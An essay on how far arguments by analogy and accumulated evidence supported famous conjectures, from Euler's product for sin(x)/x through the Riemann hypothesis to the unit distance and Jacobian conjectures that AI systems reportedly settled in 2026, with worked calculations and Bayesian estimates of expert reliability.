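While a heuristic argument assumes that no unknown relation connects the quantities in it, an argument by analogy starts from a relation already found in a similar problem. How well the analogy supports its conclusion depends on why the known result is true and whether the same reason could apply to the new problem.

In 1734 Euler used an analogy to find the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. A polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is a product with one factor (1 − x/r) for each root r. Euler treated sin(x)/x as a polynomial with infinitely many roots, at ±π, ±2π and so on, and wrote

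sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

The same function also equals 1 − x²/6 + …, so the x² terms must agree, and the sum has to be π²/6, about 1.645. This matched the value Euler had already calculated numerically.

Euler's answer was right, but his argument had a gap. The roots and the value at 0 determine a polynomial, but not a function in general. For example, multiplying sin(x)/x by eˣ changes neither, but it changes the coefficient of x² from −1/6 to 1/3. Later mathematicians proved Euler's product correct, using the facts that sin(x)/x is symmetric about 0 and doesn't grow too fast.

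The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a test for arguments by analogy in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). First, there must be a connection between the shared features and the conclusion in the known case. In mathematics, this connection is usually a proof. Second, the argument fails if something essential to that connection is known not to hold in the new case. Shared features that the proof doesn't use give little support for the conclusion, even if there are many of them.

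### The Riemann hypothesis

Euler also found that a certain sum over all whole numbers equals a product over the primes:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

The two are equal because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, as Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*. The sum makes sense only for s above 1, but Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and all its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts are all 1/2, so these zeros lie on a vertical line. Riemann wrote in 1859 that this was "very probably" true, as Connes (2026) recalls in *The Riemann Hypothesis*.

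These zeros produce the waves in Riemann's formula for the number of primes. A zero on the line produces a wave of height roughly √x / ln x, while a zero with real part 0.8 would produce a much taller wave, roughly x⁰·⁸ / ln x. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x differs from li(x) by less than (√x ln x) / (8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. When x is one million, this limit is about 550 and the actual difference is about 130.

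Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and two independent proof-checking programs accepted the proof (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Before that, mathematicians had evidence from checked cases, partial theorems, a proved analogue and a statistical resemblance, but they also had some reasons for doubt.

### Checked zeros and partial theorems

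David Platt and Tim Trudgian announced in 2020 that the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 zeros, up to a height of 3 × 10¹², all lie on the line. Such a check compares two counts. Along the line, multiplying ζ by a known factor gives a real-valued function, and each sign change of that function marks a zero on the line. A separate formula gives the total number of zeros up to the same height, on or off the line. If the two counts agree, no zero up to that height lies off the line.

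The earlier failure of the pattern in the prime counts, near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, was a reason for caution about the evidence from trillions of zeros. The number of zeros up to height t equals a smooth formula plus an irregular part, and Selberg proved that the irregular part typically has size √(ln ln t / 2) / π. This size is about 0.41 at the greatest height that Platt and Trudgian reached, and it would reach 1 only when t has about 160 million digits. These computations therefore gave little evidence against exceptions that would appear only where the zeros are much more irregular.

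J. E. Littlewood, who had proved that the pattern in the prime counts fails, wrote in 1962 that he believed the hypothesis was false and that there was "no imaginable reason why it should be true". People he asked who knew about machine computation agreed that the odds against finding an exception in a lifetime of calculation were millions to one. On that view, a search would almost certainly find no exception whether or not the hypothesis was true, so finding none was hardly evidence for it.

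Theorems gave a different kind of support by limiting how many exceptions there could be and where they could lie. In 2024 Larry Guth and James Maynard lowered the maximum number of exceptions of a particular type, beating a record that Quanta Magazine describes as more than 80 years old. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line. On 30 September OpenAI announced that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Until then, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) compares OpenAI's result with the full hypothesis.

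OpenAI's theorem was a major advance, but it should have changed few people's minds about the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem follows from the hypothesis, so believers already expected it, just as believers in Goldbach's conjecture already expected the weaker statement that GPT-6 Astra proved.

### Polynomials in place of whole numbers

The best analogy for the Riemann hypothesis replaces whole numbers with polynomials whose coefficients are remainders modulo a prime p. Irreducible polynomials, which do not factor, take the place of primes. With p = 2 there are 1,024 polynomials of degree 10, and 99 of them are irreducible. The simplest estimate, that one in ten is irreducible, gives 102.4. The error of 3.4 is close to √1,024 / 10 = 3.2, and the Riemann hypothesis predicts errors of this square-root size for primes.

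Number theorists call this the function-field setting, where curves give harder versions of the problem. Emil Artin proposed a Riemann hypothesis for some of these curves in the 1920s. Helmut Hasse proved it for elliptic curves in 1933, and André Weil for all curves in the 1940s. Pierre Deligne extended it to equations in any number of variables in 1974.

We can check one case by hand. If an elliptic curve has Nₚ points modulo p, then s is a zero of its zeta function exactly when T = p⁻ˢ solves

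pT² − aT + 1 = 0, where a = p + 1 − Nₚ.

The curve y² + y = x³ − x has 8 points modulo 5, including the point at infinity, so a = −2 and T = −0.2 ± 0.4i. Both solutions have absolute value 1/√5, so s has real part 1/2. The same happens for any elliptic curve with |a| ≤ 2√p, and Hasse proved that this bound always holds.

Weil's proof uses the Frobenius map, which raises each coordinate of a point to the power p and fixes exactly the points we want to count. Weil counted them as the intersections of two curves on a surface made of pairs of points, and he got the bound from an inequality that holds on such surfaces. The proof required a lot of new algebraic geometry, and *The Riemann Hypothesis (Part 3)* (2019) quotes his recollection that "all the foundations would have to be redone".

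This analogy had a serious weakness by Bartha's test because, although whole numbers have zeta functions and primes, nobody knew what should replace the Frobenius map or the surface. Petitot describes function fields as an intermediate world between number theory and the geometry of Riemann surfaces. Petitot also discusses a strategy that Connes had for adapting Weil's proof to the original hypothesis, though it had not produced a proof.

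The function-field theorem still deserved a lot of weight, because it covers infinitely many functions that share the important features of ζ. A close lookalike shows which features those are. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied

1 + c/2ˢ − c/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + 0/5ˢ + …, with c ≈ 0.284,

where the five coefficients repeat forever. This function has the same kind of symmetry about the line as ζ, and infinitely many zeros on it. But it also has a zero near 0.81 + 85.7i, well off the line. Unlike ζ and the function-field examples, it has no product over primes. Symmetry alone was therefore no reason to believe the hypothesis.

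### Random matrices, and a hypothesis that is only just true

In 1972 Hugh Montgomery studied how often two zeros on the line lie a given distance apart. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis and working partly by conjecture, he arrived at

1 − (sin πu / πu)²,

where u is the distance in units of the average spacing, and a value of 1 means as often as for randomly scattered points. At a tenth of the average spacing it is only about 0.03, so the zeros seem to repel each other. The physicist Freeman Dyson recognized the formula from his work on random Hermitian matrices, which physicists use to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. Andrew Odlyzko then computed zeros far up the line, and their spacings agreed closely with the prediction.

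The match was exciting because the eigenvalues of a Hermitian matrix are always real numbers. If the heights of the zeros were the eigenvalues of an infinite version of such a matrix, all the zeros would have to be on the line. In function fields, the zeros do come from the eigenvalues of a matrix, which is given by the Frobenius map. Nicholas Katz and Peter Sarnak proved in the 1990s that, in large families, these zeros have random-matrix statistics.

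The match is weaker evidence for the Riemann hypothesis than it looks. Moving one zero in a billion off the critical line would barely change the statistics, and Odlyzko's zeros were all on the line already. The match does support the function-field analogy, because someone could have used the analogy to predict it, and that prediction might have failed.

Some zeros also come close to violating the hypothesis. In 1956 D. H. Lehmer found two at heights of about 7,005.063 and 7,005.101, 4% of the average spacing apart. The real-valued function barely crosses zero between them. If it had turned back just before reaching zero, those two zeros would have been off the line. Montgomery's formula predicts about half a pair this close among the first 6,700 zeros, so finding one was not surprising.

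Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao made this closeness precise in 2018. One can rewrite ζ so that its zeros on the critical line become real numbers, then evolve the result under the heat equation. Running time forward evens out the spacing of the zeros, while running it backward makes neighboring zeros collide and leave the real line in pairs. The de Bruijn–Newman constant Λ is the earliest time from which all the zeros are real, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Λ ≤ 0. Rodgers and Tao proved that Λ ≥ 0, as Charles Newman had conjectured in 1976, so the hypothesis can be true only if Λ is exactly 0.

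The theorem that Λ ≥ 0 counts against the Riemann hypothesis, because Λ ≥ 0 would automatically be true if the hypothesis were false. But it is weak evidence for most specialists, who expected Newman's conjecture to hold in any case. For example, someone who gave the Riemann hypothesis a 90% chance, and was 95% sure that Λ was exactly 0 if the hypothesis was true, should have lowered her credence to 89.5%.

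### What the proof used

The November proof uses the function-field analogy, but not Weil's method. By Alpöge's account, it descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to prove the theorem for some curves, and that Wolfgang Schmidt and Enrico Bombieri later extended to all curves. To bound the number N of points on a curve, Stepanov constructed a function that is zero to order m at each of those points, meaning that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. If the function has at most D zeros in total, counted with these orders, then mN ≤ D, and so N ≤ D/m. To get a good bound, m must be large without D becoming too large.

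Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what could replace the order m. Alpöge and Claude used a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn certain highly symmetric functions into others. Baiying Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a version in ordinary mathematical language. For a sum over primes up to x, the chain has about √x steps, and one determinant built from it has both a lower and an upper bound. Simplified, comparing them gives

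A − (errors) ≤ A − mR + (errors),

where m is the length of the chain and R measures how far a weighted sum over primes exceeds its expected value. The large quantity A cancels, so R is at most the errors divided by m, just as Stepanov's N is at most D/m. This limits the sum only from above, but that is enough. A zero to the right of the line would make the sum swing too far in both directions. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps this last step in detail.

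In hindsight, the missing Frobenius map and surface mattered less than they seemed to. Weil's proof needed both, but Schmidt and Bombieri had proved the same theorem by Stepanov's method, without Weil's inequality for surfaces. Someone applying Bartha's test should look at every known proof of the analogous result, because the new problem may lack what one proof needs but have a substitute for what another needs.

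Littlewood was right that the computations were weak evidence, but he was too quick to say that there was no imaginable reason for the hypothesis to be true, since Weil had published his proof for function fields 14 years earlier. The random-matrix statistics deserved some weight, mostly as a sign that the analogy with function fields was deep. The near misses deserved very little, because the zeros were expected to be irregular.

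By November the accumulated evidence had left some specialists with almost no doubt. In *数学进入了一个新纪元*, 龙 (2026) reports Maynard saying that he had believed the hypothesis the day before the announcement and still believed it. He put his confidence that the proof was correct at 98 or 99%. Other number theorists think the reason why the hypothesis is true is yet to be understood. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) compares Alpöge to someone who has taken a book off a shelf, and says everyone can now try to read it.

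We can learn little from one success about how reliable this sort of evidence is. Suppose we think it equally likely that conjectures with this much support are true 95% of the time or 70% of the time. Learning that one of them is true raises the probability of the 95% rate from 50% to only 58%. Further theorems from the same method add less than we might expect from their number. On 29 November, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the result to many other zeta functions, but the evidence for those had never been independent of the evidence for ζ.

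### Analogies that misled

Euler proved that no cube is a sum of two smaller cubes, which is Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 3. Three smaller cubes can sum to a cube, as in 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³. In 1769 Euler proposed that the pattern continues, so that an nth power is never a sum of fewer than n smaller nth powers. Fourth powers seemed to fit the pattern when R. Norrie found in 1911 that 30⁴ + 120⁴ + 272⁴ + 315⁴ = 353⁴.

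Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted the conjecture in 1966 with a direct search on a CDC 6600 computer, which found four fifth powers that sum to a fifth power:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

There are about 18 million ways to choose four numbers below 144, too many for Euler to try but easy for a computer.

Euler's conjecture has the same form as Fermat's theorem, but the reasons for believing the theorem don't carry over. Euler's proof of Fermat's theorem for cubes starts by factoring x³ + y³, and sums of three or more like powers have no such factorization. The counting argument for fourth powers also gives different results for the two statements. If the numbers are around N, the expected number of ways to write an nth power as a sum of two others is about N³⁻ⁿ, which shrinks quickly for n above 3. For a sum of n − 1 others, the expected number stays roughly constant each time N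 doubles, so we should expect infinitely many counterexamples to Euler's conjecture at every exponent above 3.

In the invariant subspace problem, two analogies supported opposite answers. An operator T is a rule that sends vectors to vectors and respects addition and scaling, and an invariant subspace is a smaller, nonzero space that T maps into itself. Every complex square matrix of size at least 2 has one, because the polynomial equation det(T − λI) = 0 has a solution λ. There is then a nonzero vector v with Tv = λv, and T maps the line through v into itself.

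The problem is whether this remains true for every bounded operator on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles. The finite-dimensional proof fails because an operator may have no such vector v. For example, the operator that replaces a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 by its integral from 0 to x has none. It does have invariant subspaces, such as the functions that are zero on the first half of the interval, but for a different reason. Victor Lomonosov proved in 1973 that a large class of operators has invariant subspaces, which sustained hope for a positive answer.

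The other analogy came from Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but there may be no notion of the angle between them. In the 1970s Per Enflo built an operator without an invariant subspace on a Banach space designed for the purpose, and in 1985 Charles Read built one on a standard space of sequences. These examples show that infinite dimension alone doesn't guarantee an invariant subspace. They didn't settle the question for Hilbert space, because Hilbert space is reflexive and none of the spaces in the examples were, a difference that might have mattered.

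In *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces*, Enflo himself (2023) announced a proof that every bounded operator on Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, as the analogy with matrices suggests. The counterexample of December 2026 shows that the statement is false. For its operator T and every nonzero vector v, combinations of v, Tv, T²v and so on come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space, a property that *Invariant subspace problem* derives for any counterexample.

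## Long-held conjectures that AI refuted in 2026

Some of the other conjectures that AI systems refuted in 2026 had most specialists on their side, partly because they had stood for decades.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more by picking a longer distance that occurs often in the grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, and the shrunken grid has about 8n unit distances. The distance √1,105 gives about 16n, because 1,105 has one more prime factor (17) that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the count.

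The chosen distance has to fit inside the grid, which limits the number of primes. The count therefore grows like n to the power 1 + c/ln ln n, where c is a constant, so the exponent slowly falls toward 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. He could prove only that the exponent is at most 3/2, using the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this bound to 4/3 in 1984, and nobody has lowered it since.

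In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues also describe what mathematicians had believed before the refutation. Noga Alon of Princeton calls Erdős's answer "the common belief" and thinks everyone in combinatorial geometry had worked on the problem. Gowers had thought about it a little, but writes that "it never occurred to me to try to disprove it". He knew that the conjecture implies another by Erdős, about the number of different distances among n points. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had almost completely proved that weaker conjecture, so he expected a proof of the stronger one to follow.

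The conjecture also had support by analogy, since it holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. OpenAI (2026) cites theorems to this effect by Jiří Matoušek and by Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, gives the second theorem as one reason the conjecture was widely believed. The analogy was poor by Bartha's test. Erdős's grid works because x² + y² factors as (x + yi)(x − yi), which ties ordinary distance to prime numbers, and a typical distance formula has no such factorization.

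Grid points correspond to numbers x + yi, which belong to a number field of degree 2. A number field is a system made by adding roots of a polynomial to the fractions. Erdős kept this field and used more and more primes. For the refutation, OpenAI's model instead kept a fixed set of primes and used fields of increasing degree d. In suitable fields, each of those primes splits into a number of factors proportional to d, and each factor offers a choice. The number of points then grows like aᵈ and the number of unit distances at each point like bᵈ, for constants a and b above 1. With n = aᵈ points, the total number of unit distances is about n to the power 1 + ln b / ln a, and this exponent doesn't fall as d grows. The main difficulty is finding fields for which b stays above 1. A theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich from the 1960s gives an infinite sequence of such fields.

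In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the formula guarantees more unit-distance pairs than the 2n of an ordinary grid only once n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised the exponent to 1.014114. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online table of records, lists later values up to 1.0358 but marks them as unverified. Even Sawin's formula guarantees 2n pairs only above 10²¹ points, ignoring a constant factor, so nobody could have found this construction by experimenting with small sets of points.

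Arithmetic alone couldn't verify an infinite family of examples, so people had to check a proof. According to Sawin, Lijie Chen ran the model at OpenAI, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its argument. They then asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory and was soon convinced. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks people might have been less willing to check a longer proof. In June, AI systems took one day to formalize Alpöge's one-page disproof of the 1946 version, in which c must be a fixed constant. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* explains that this theorem is weaker than OpenAI's because it doesn't keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

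### Why people missed the construction

According to Bloom, finding the counterexample required a good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to see that suitable fields exist. If one specialist in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four, and there would be about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 specialists did. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a famous problem can get a lot of attention with almost no search for a counterexample.

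Sawin explains why even someone who tried other number fields might have stopped. The natural generalization takes larger and larger sets of points from a single field. Every field gives the same growth rate that Erdős had found, which gives no hint that a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He considered letting the degree increase, but found that "a very scary dynamic" because so many quantities change at once.

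Most of the effort had gone into upper bounds. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) describes a project from 2015 to 2021 that aimed to show that the exponent 4/3 is too high. Senger got stuck, but success wouldn't have refuted the conjecture either, since the true exponent may well lie between 1.014 and 4/3.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks experts like her coauthors would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the AI's. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a team. Wood's claim is easier to make afterward, and Tsimerman warns against calling a finished proof obvious. Results from other AI systems give her view some support. Liu notes that Anthropic reported a slightly weaker disproof by Claude Mythos within days. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that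 reached the same central idea without internet access. Its developers already knew that a counterexample existed when they chose the problem, so this is weaker evidence than a discovery made without that knowledge.

Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom and three others used techniques related to the neglected method to refute Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers, the conjecture that, roughly, a set of numbers must produce either many sums or many products. The version for whole numbers is still open. The long survival of both conjectures did not amount to two fully independent pieces of evidence, because it was partly due to the same oversight.

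### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map sends a point (x, y, z) to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant, which we compute from the partial derivatives, measures how much the map scales volume near each point. If the determinant isn't 0 at a point, the map has an inverse near that point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse. The Jacobian conjecture is that it must, for complex coordinates in any number of dimensions. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

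*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) reviews the earlier progress. Wang proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree at most 2 in every dimension, and Moh proved it for degree at most 100 in dimension two. Sergey Pinchuk found a map of the real plane that is not reversible although its Jacobian determinant is never 0. The determinant varies from point to point, so the map didn't violate the conjecture, but it showed that a map can be reversible near every point without being reversible as a whole.

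Stephen Smale put the Jacobian conjecture on a 1998 list of 18 major problems, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Its inclusion shows the problem's importance but not how many people expected the conjecture to be true. In a 2017 Math Stack Exchange post, quoted in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, someone wrote that for all anyone knew "some smart undergraduate can simply write a formula" that refutes it.

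On 20 July 2026 Alpöge posted such a formula, which he had found with Claude Fable after Akhil Mathew prompted the question. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) prints it as

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

We can compute the determinant directly from the nine partial derivatives, but a change of variables shortens the calculation. Where x is not 0, let w = 1/x, v = y + 1/x and c = f₃. Substituting these gives f₁ = vw + v² − cv³ and f₂ = 2w + 4v − 3cv².

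1. The map from (x, y, z) to (v, w, c) has determinant −x.
2. The map from (v, w, c) to (f₁, f₂, f₃) has determinant 2(w + 2v − 3cv²) − v(4 − 6cv), which simplifies to 2w, or 2/x.
3. Determinants multiply when one map follows another, so the whole map has determinant −x × 2/x = −2. Because the determinant is a polynomial, it must also be −2 where x = 0.

The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For the first point, this follows directly from substituting into the formulas. At the second, both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

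The new variables also explain why this happens. If we eliminate w, we get

cv³ − 2v² + f₂v − 2f₁ = 0.

For a given image (f₁, f₂, f₃), this is a cubic equation in v, since c = f₃. It usually has three distinct roots, each from a different starting point, so the map is typically three-to-one.

This refutation is easy to verify because it takes only one example and some arithmetic. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, and others posted Lean checks on the day of the announcement. Finding the example is much harder. Three polynomials of degree at most 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients, and even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are more than 10¹⁷¹ maps. A good idea can greatly shorten the search. *An elementary way to find a counterexample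 to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the fact that no component of an invertible polynomial map can factor, then looks for polynomials that do factor and tries to complete them to a map with constant Jacobian determinant. Alpöge's f₃, for example, factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z).

We can extend the counterexample to any higher dimension by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged, but the conjecture is still open in dimension two. By Moh's theorem, any counterexample there has degree above 100, whereas one of degree 7 exists in dimension three. This is a reason to treat the two cases differently, though the refutation in dimension three should still lower confidence in the two-dimensional conjecture somewhat. Liu says that experts mostly care about dimension two, so few of them may have searched seriously in dimension three.

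### Multiplication and the Fourier transform

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster method, overturning the belief that none existed. Scientific American illustrates it with 12 × 34, for which the school method needs four products of digits. Karatsuba's method needs three products: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 leaves 10, which is the sum of the other two products, 1 × 4 and 2 × 3. The answer is 3 hundreds, 10 tens and 8 ones, or 408.

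In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced multiplication to about n × log n × log log n steps and conjectured that the fewest possible was about n log n. Communications of the ACM reports that computer scientists found the extra log log n inelegant, and that no one thought multiplication could become about as fast as addition, which takes roughly n steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven eventually removed the extra factor in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, which showed that n log n steps are enough but did not rule out a faster method.

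Fast multiplication relies on the discrete Fourier transform, which converts n samples of a signal into the strengths of n frequencies. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which computes it in about n log n operations. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes the theoretical support for thinking this was the minimum. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that n log n operations are necessary if no constant in the calculation is larger than 1, and others later proved similar results under different restrictions. Those theorems were correct, but anyone who took them as evidence that n log n was the minimum for all algorithms had to assume that breaking the restrictions wouldn't help.

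OpenAI's October release included an algorithm that multiplies integers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the new bound "utterly ridiculous" because n log n was "widely believed to be optimal". He had not checked most of the details but thought the result plausible. Verifying a faster algorithm is harder than verifying the Jacobian map, because someone has to prove a bound on its running time for every input. Timing the algorithm would not help, since its constant factors make it useless at any practical size, which is what Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, means by calling it "galactic".

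*A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026) gives a machine-checked algorithm for the Fourier transform that saves a factor of about (log n)⁰·⁰⁰³⁰². Ignoring constants, the saving reaches a factor of 2 only when n has more than 10⁹⁹ digits. On 24 November OpenAI proved a much stronger theorem. For circuits that form weighted sums of earlier values, the minimum size is about n times the square root of log n, apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of log n. For a million samples, this allows a gain of at most a factor of four or five, ignoring constants. Lean proofs cover the upper and lower bounds, and Maier reports that a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt them within a day.

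Experts had wrongly ruled out an algorithm for the Fourier transform, but they can also expect too much of algorithms. Multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n to the power ω operations, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, remembers colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" that ω is 2. OpenAI proved in November that ω is 9/4, so the algorithm they believed in doesn't exist. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that two checking programs accepted a rebuilt version of the Lean proof.

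### How hard had people looked?

Failed attempts to refute an old conjecture are evidence that it is true, while failed attempts to prove it are evidence that it is false. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 90%. She thinks that by now mathematicians would have refuted the conjecture with probability 10% if it were false, and proved it with probability 30% if it were true. Learning that it is still open should lower her credence to 87.5%. If we swap the 10% and the 30%, her credence should rise to 92%. Age alone is therefore weak evidence, and can even count against a conjecture when most people have been trying to prove it.

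Recollections by Bloom, Gowers and Wood suggest that few people had searched for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Bloom thinks that Erdős grew more confident in the conjecture as decades passed without a better construction, and his confidence gave others less reason to look for one. By contrast, Arul Shankar, who read the reasoning of OpenAI's model, found that it had spent most of its effort trying to construct a counterexample.

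This explanation fits multiplication less well, because a faster algorithm would have been valuable whatever people believed, and specialists spent decades looking for one. But they were mostly trying to reach n log n, and once Harvey and van der Hoeven reached it, anyone who thought it optimal had little reason to continue. The earlier failures show how hard the problem was, but only a few came from attempts to go below n log n.

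### Which refutations reach the public

These cases may be weak evidence about expert judgment because they are a selected sample. OpenAI found the unit distance refutation while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and it announced a famous success rather than the average result. Such announcements can leave out many failures. Quanta Magazine reports that in one Google DeepMind project, an AI agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems.

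AI systems have also confirmed beliefs that specialists held. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson mentions proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the difficulty of computing certain polynomials. His *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* lists some of the ten results from August, which include both a refutation of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a proof that approximating the closest point in a lattice is hard. In October, however, OpenAI announced that it had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science*, notes that the refutation came with a Lean formalization.

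Even if companies announced every result, the settled conjectures could be a biased sample, because some false conjectures are easier to settle than true ones. Gowers was relieved that the unit distance result was a disproof, since he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 widely believed conjectures are false, and that AI systems settle 20 of those 50 but only 95 of the 950 true ones. Then 17% of the settled conjectures are false, compared with 5% of all 1,000. Someone who judged experts by these early results would think them much less reliable than they are.

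The objection is strong against any estimate of how often experts are wrong, but weaker against explanations of particular mistakes. Gowers's reason for trusting the unit distance conjecture was poor no matter how many other problems OpenAI failed to solve. Estimating how often long-held conjectures are false requires a list of problems chosen before anyone knows the answers.

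## How often conjectures turn out false when AI settles them in bulk

In 2026 several researchers listed open problems in advance and had AI systems attempt every one, so that failures would be as visible as successes. Adamczewski did this in OEIS Open with 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Contributors to the encyclopedia typically compute the first terms of a sequence and record any pattern they notice, so most of these conjectures are based on checked cases.

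The list comes from Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They used Google's model Gemini to pick 500 of 2,649 open conjectures that were interesting and suited to automated proof, but not famous. A Gemini-based agent translated the conjectures into Lean. Eight dropped out for technical reasons, leaving 492. Adamczewski used this list unchanged, giving each conjecture to language models that could use Lean and some mathematical software. A model can submit a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, and a checking program accepts it only if it proves exactly the given formal statement.

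With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. The more elaborate system that Tsoukalas and colleagues built had settled 44 (9%). On a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 did best, settling 44%. A tenfold increase in spending raised the share settled by about ten percentage points. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference, so the models were probably not just looking up answers.

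Adamczewski describes the 100 most expensive of the 153 results that the two Claude models obtained, of which 76 are proofs and 24 are refutations. The other 53 cost about $3 or less each. Depending on how many of those are refutations, the share of refutations among all 153 could be anywhere from 16% to 50%. The results for the random hundred, which include the cheap ones, suggest that the share is close to half.

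*Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) advises contributors to be skeptical of any conjecture settled for less than $5, because the formal statement may be wrong and easier than the intended one. At least 68 of the 153 results cost less than that. Of the 85 listed at $5 or more, 22 (26%) are refutations. One of these 22 refuted a Lean statement that had garbled the original conjecture.

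### Where the counterexamples were

Nineteen of the 24 refutations give a specific number at which the pattern fails. We leave out the garbled conjecture. Two nearly identical conjectures fail at the same number, the square of the Wolstenholme prime 16,843, so 17 different numbers remain, ranging from 1,408 to about 2.9 × 10¹⁹. The table shows six of them. In its first row, φ(m) is how many of the numbers from 1 to m share no factor above 1 with m.

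| Conjecture, slightly simplified | Proposed by | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| For every n above 5, some k below n makes (k + 1) to the power φ(n − k)/2, minus k, a prime | Zhi-Wei Sun, 2013 | 1,408 |
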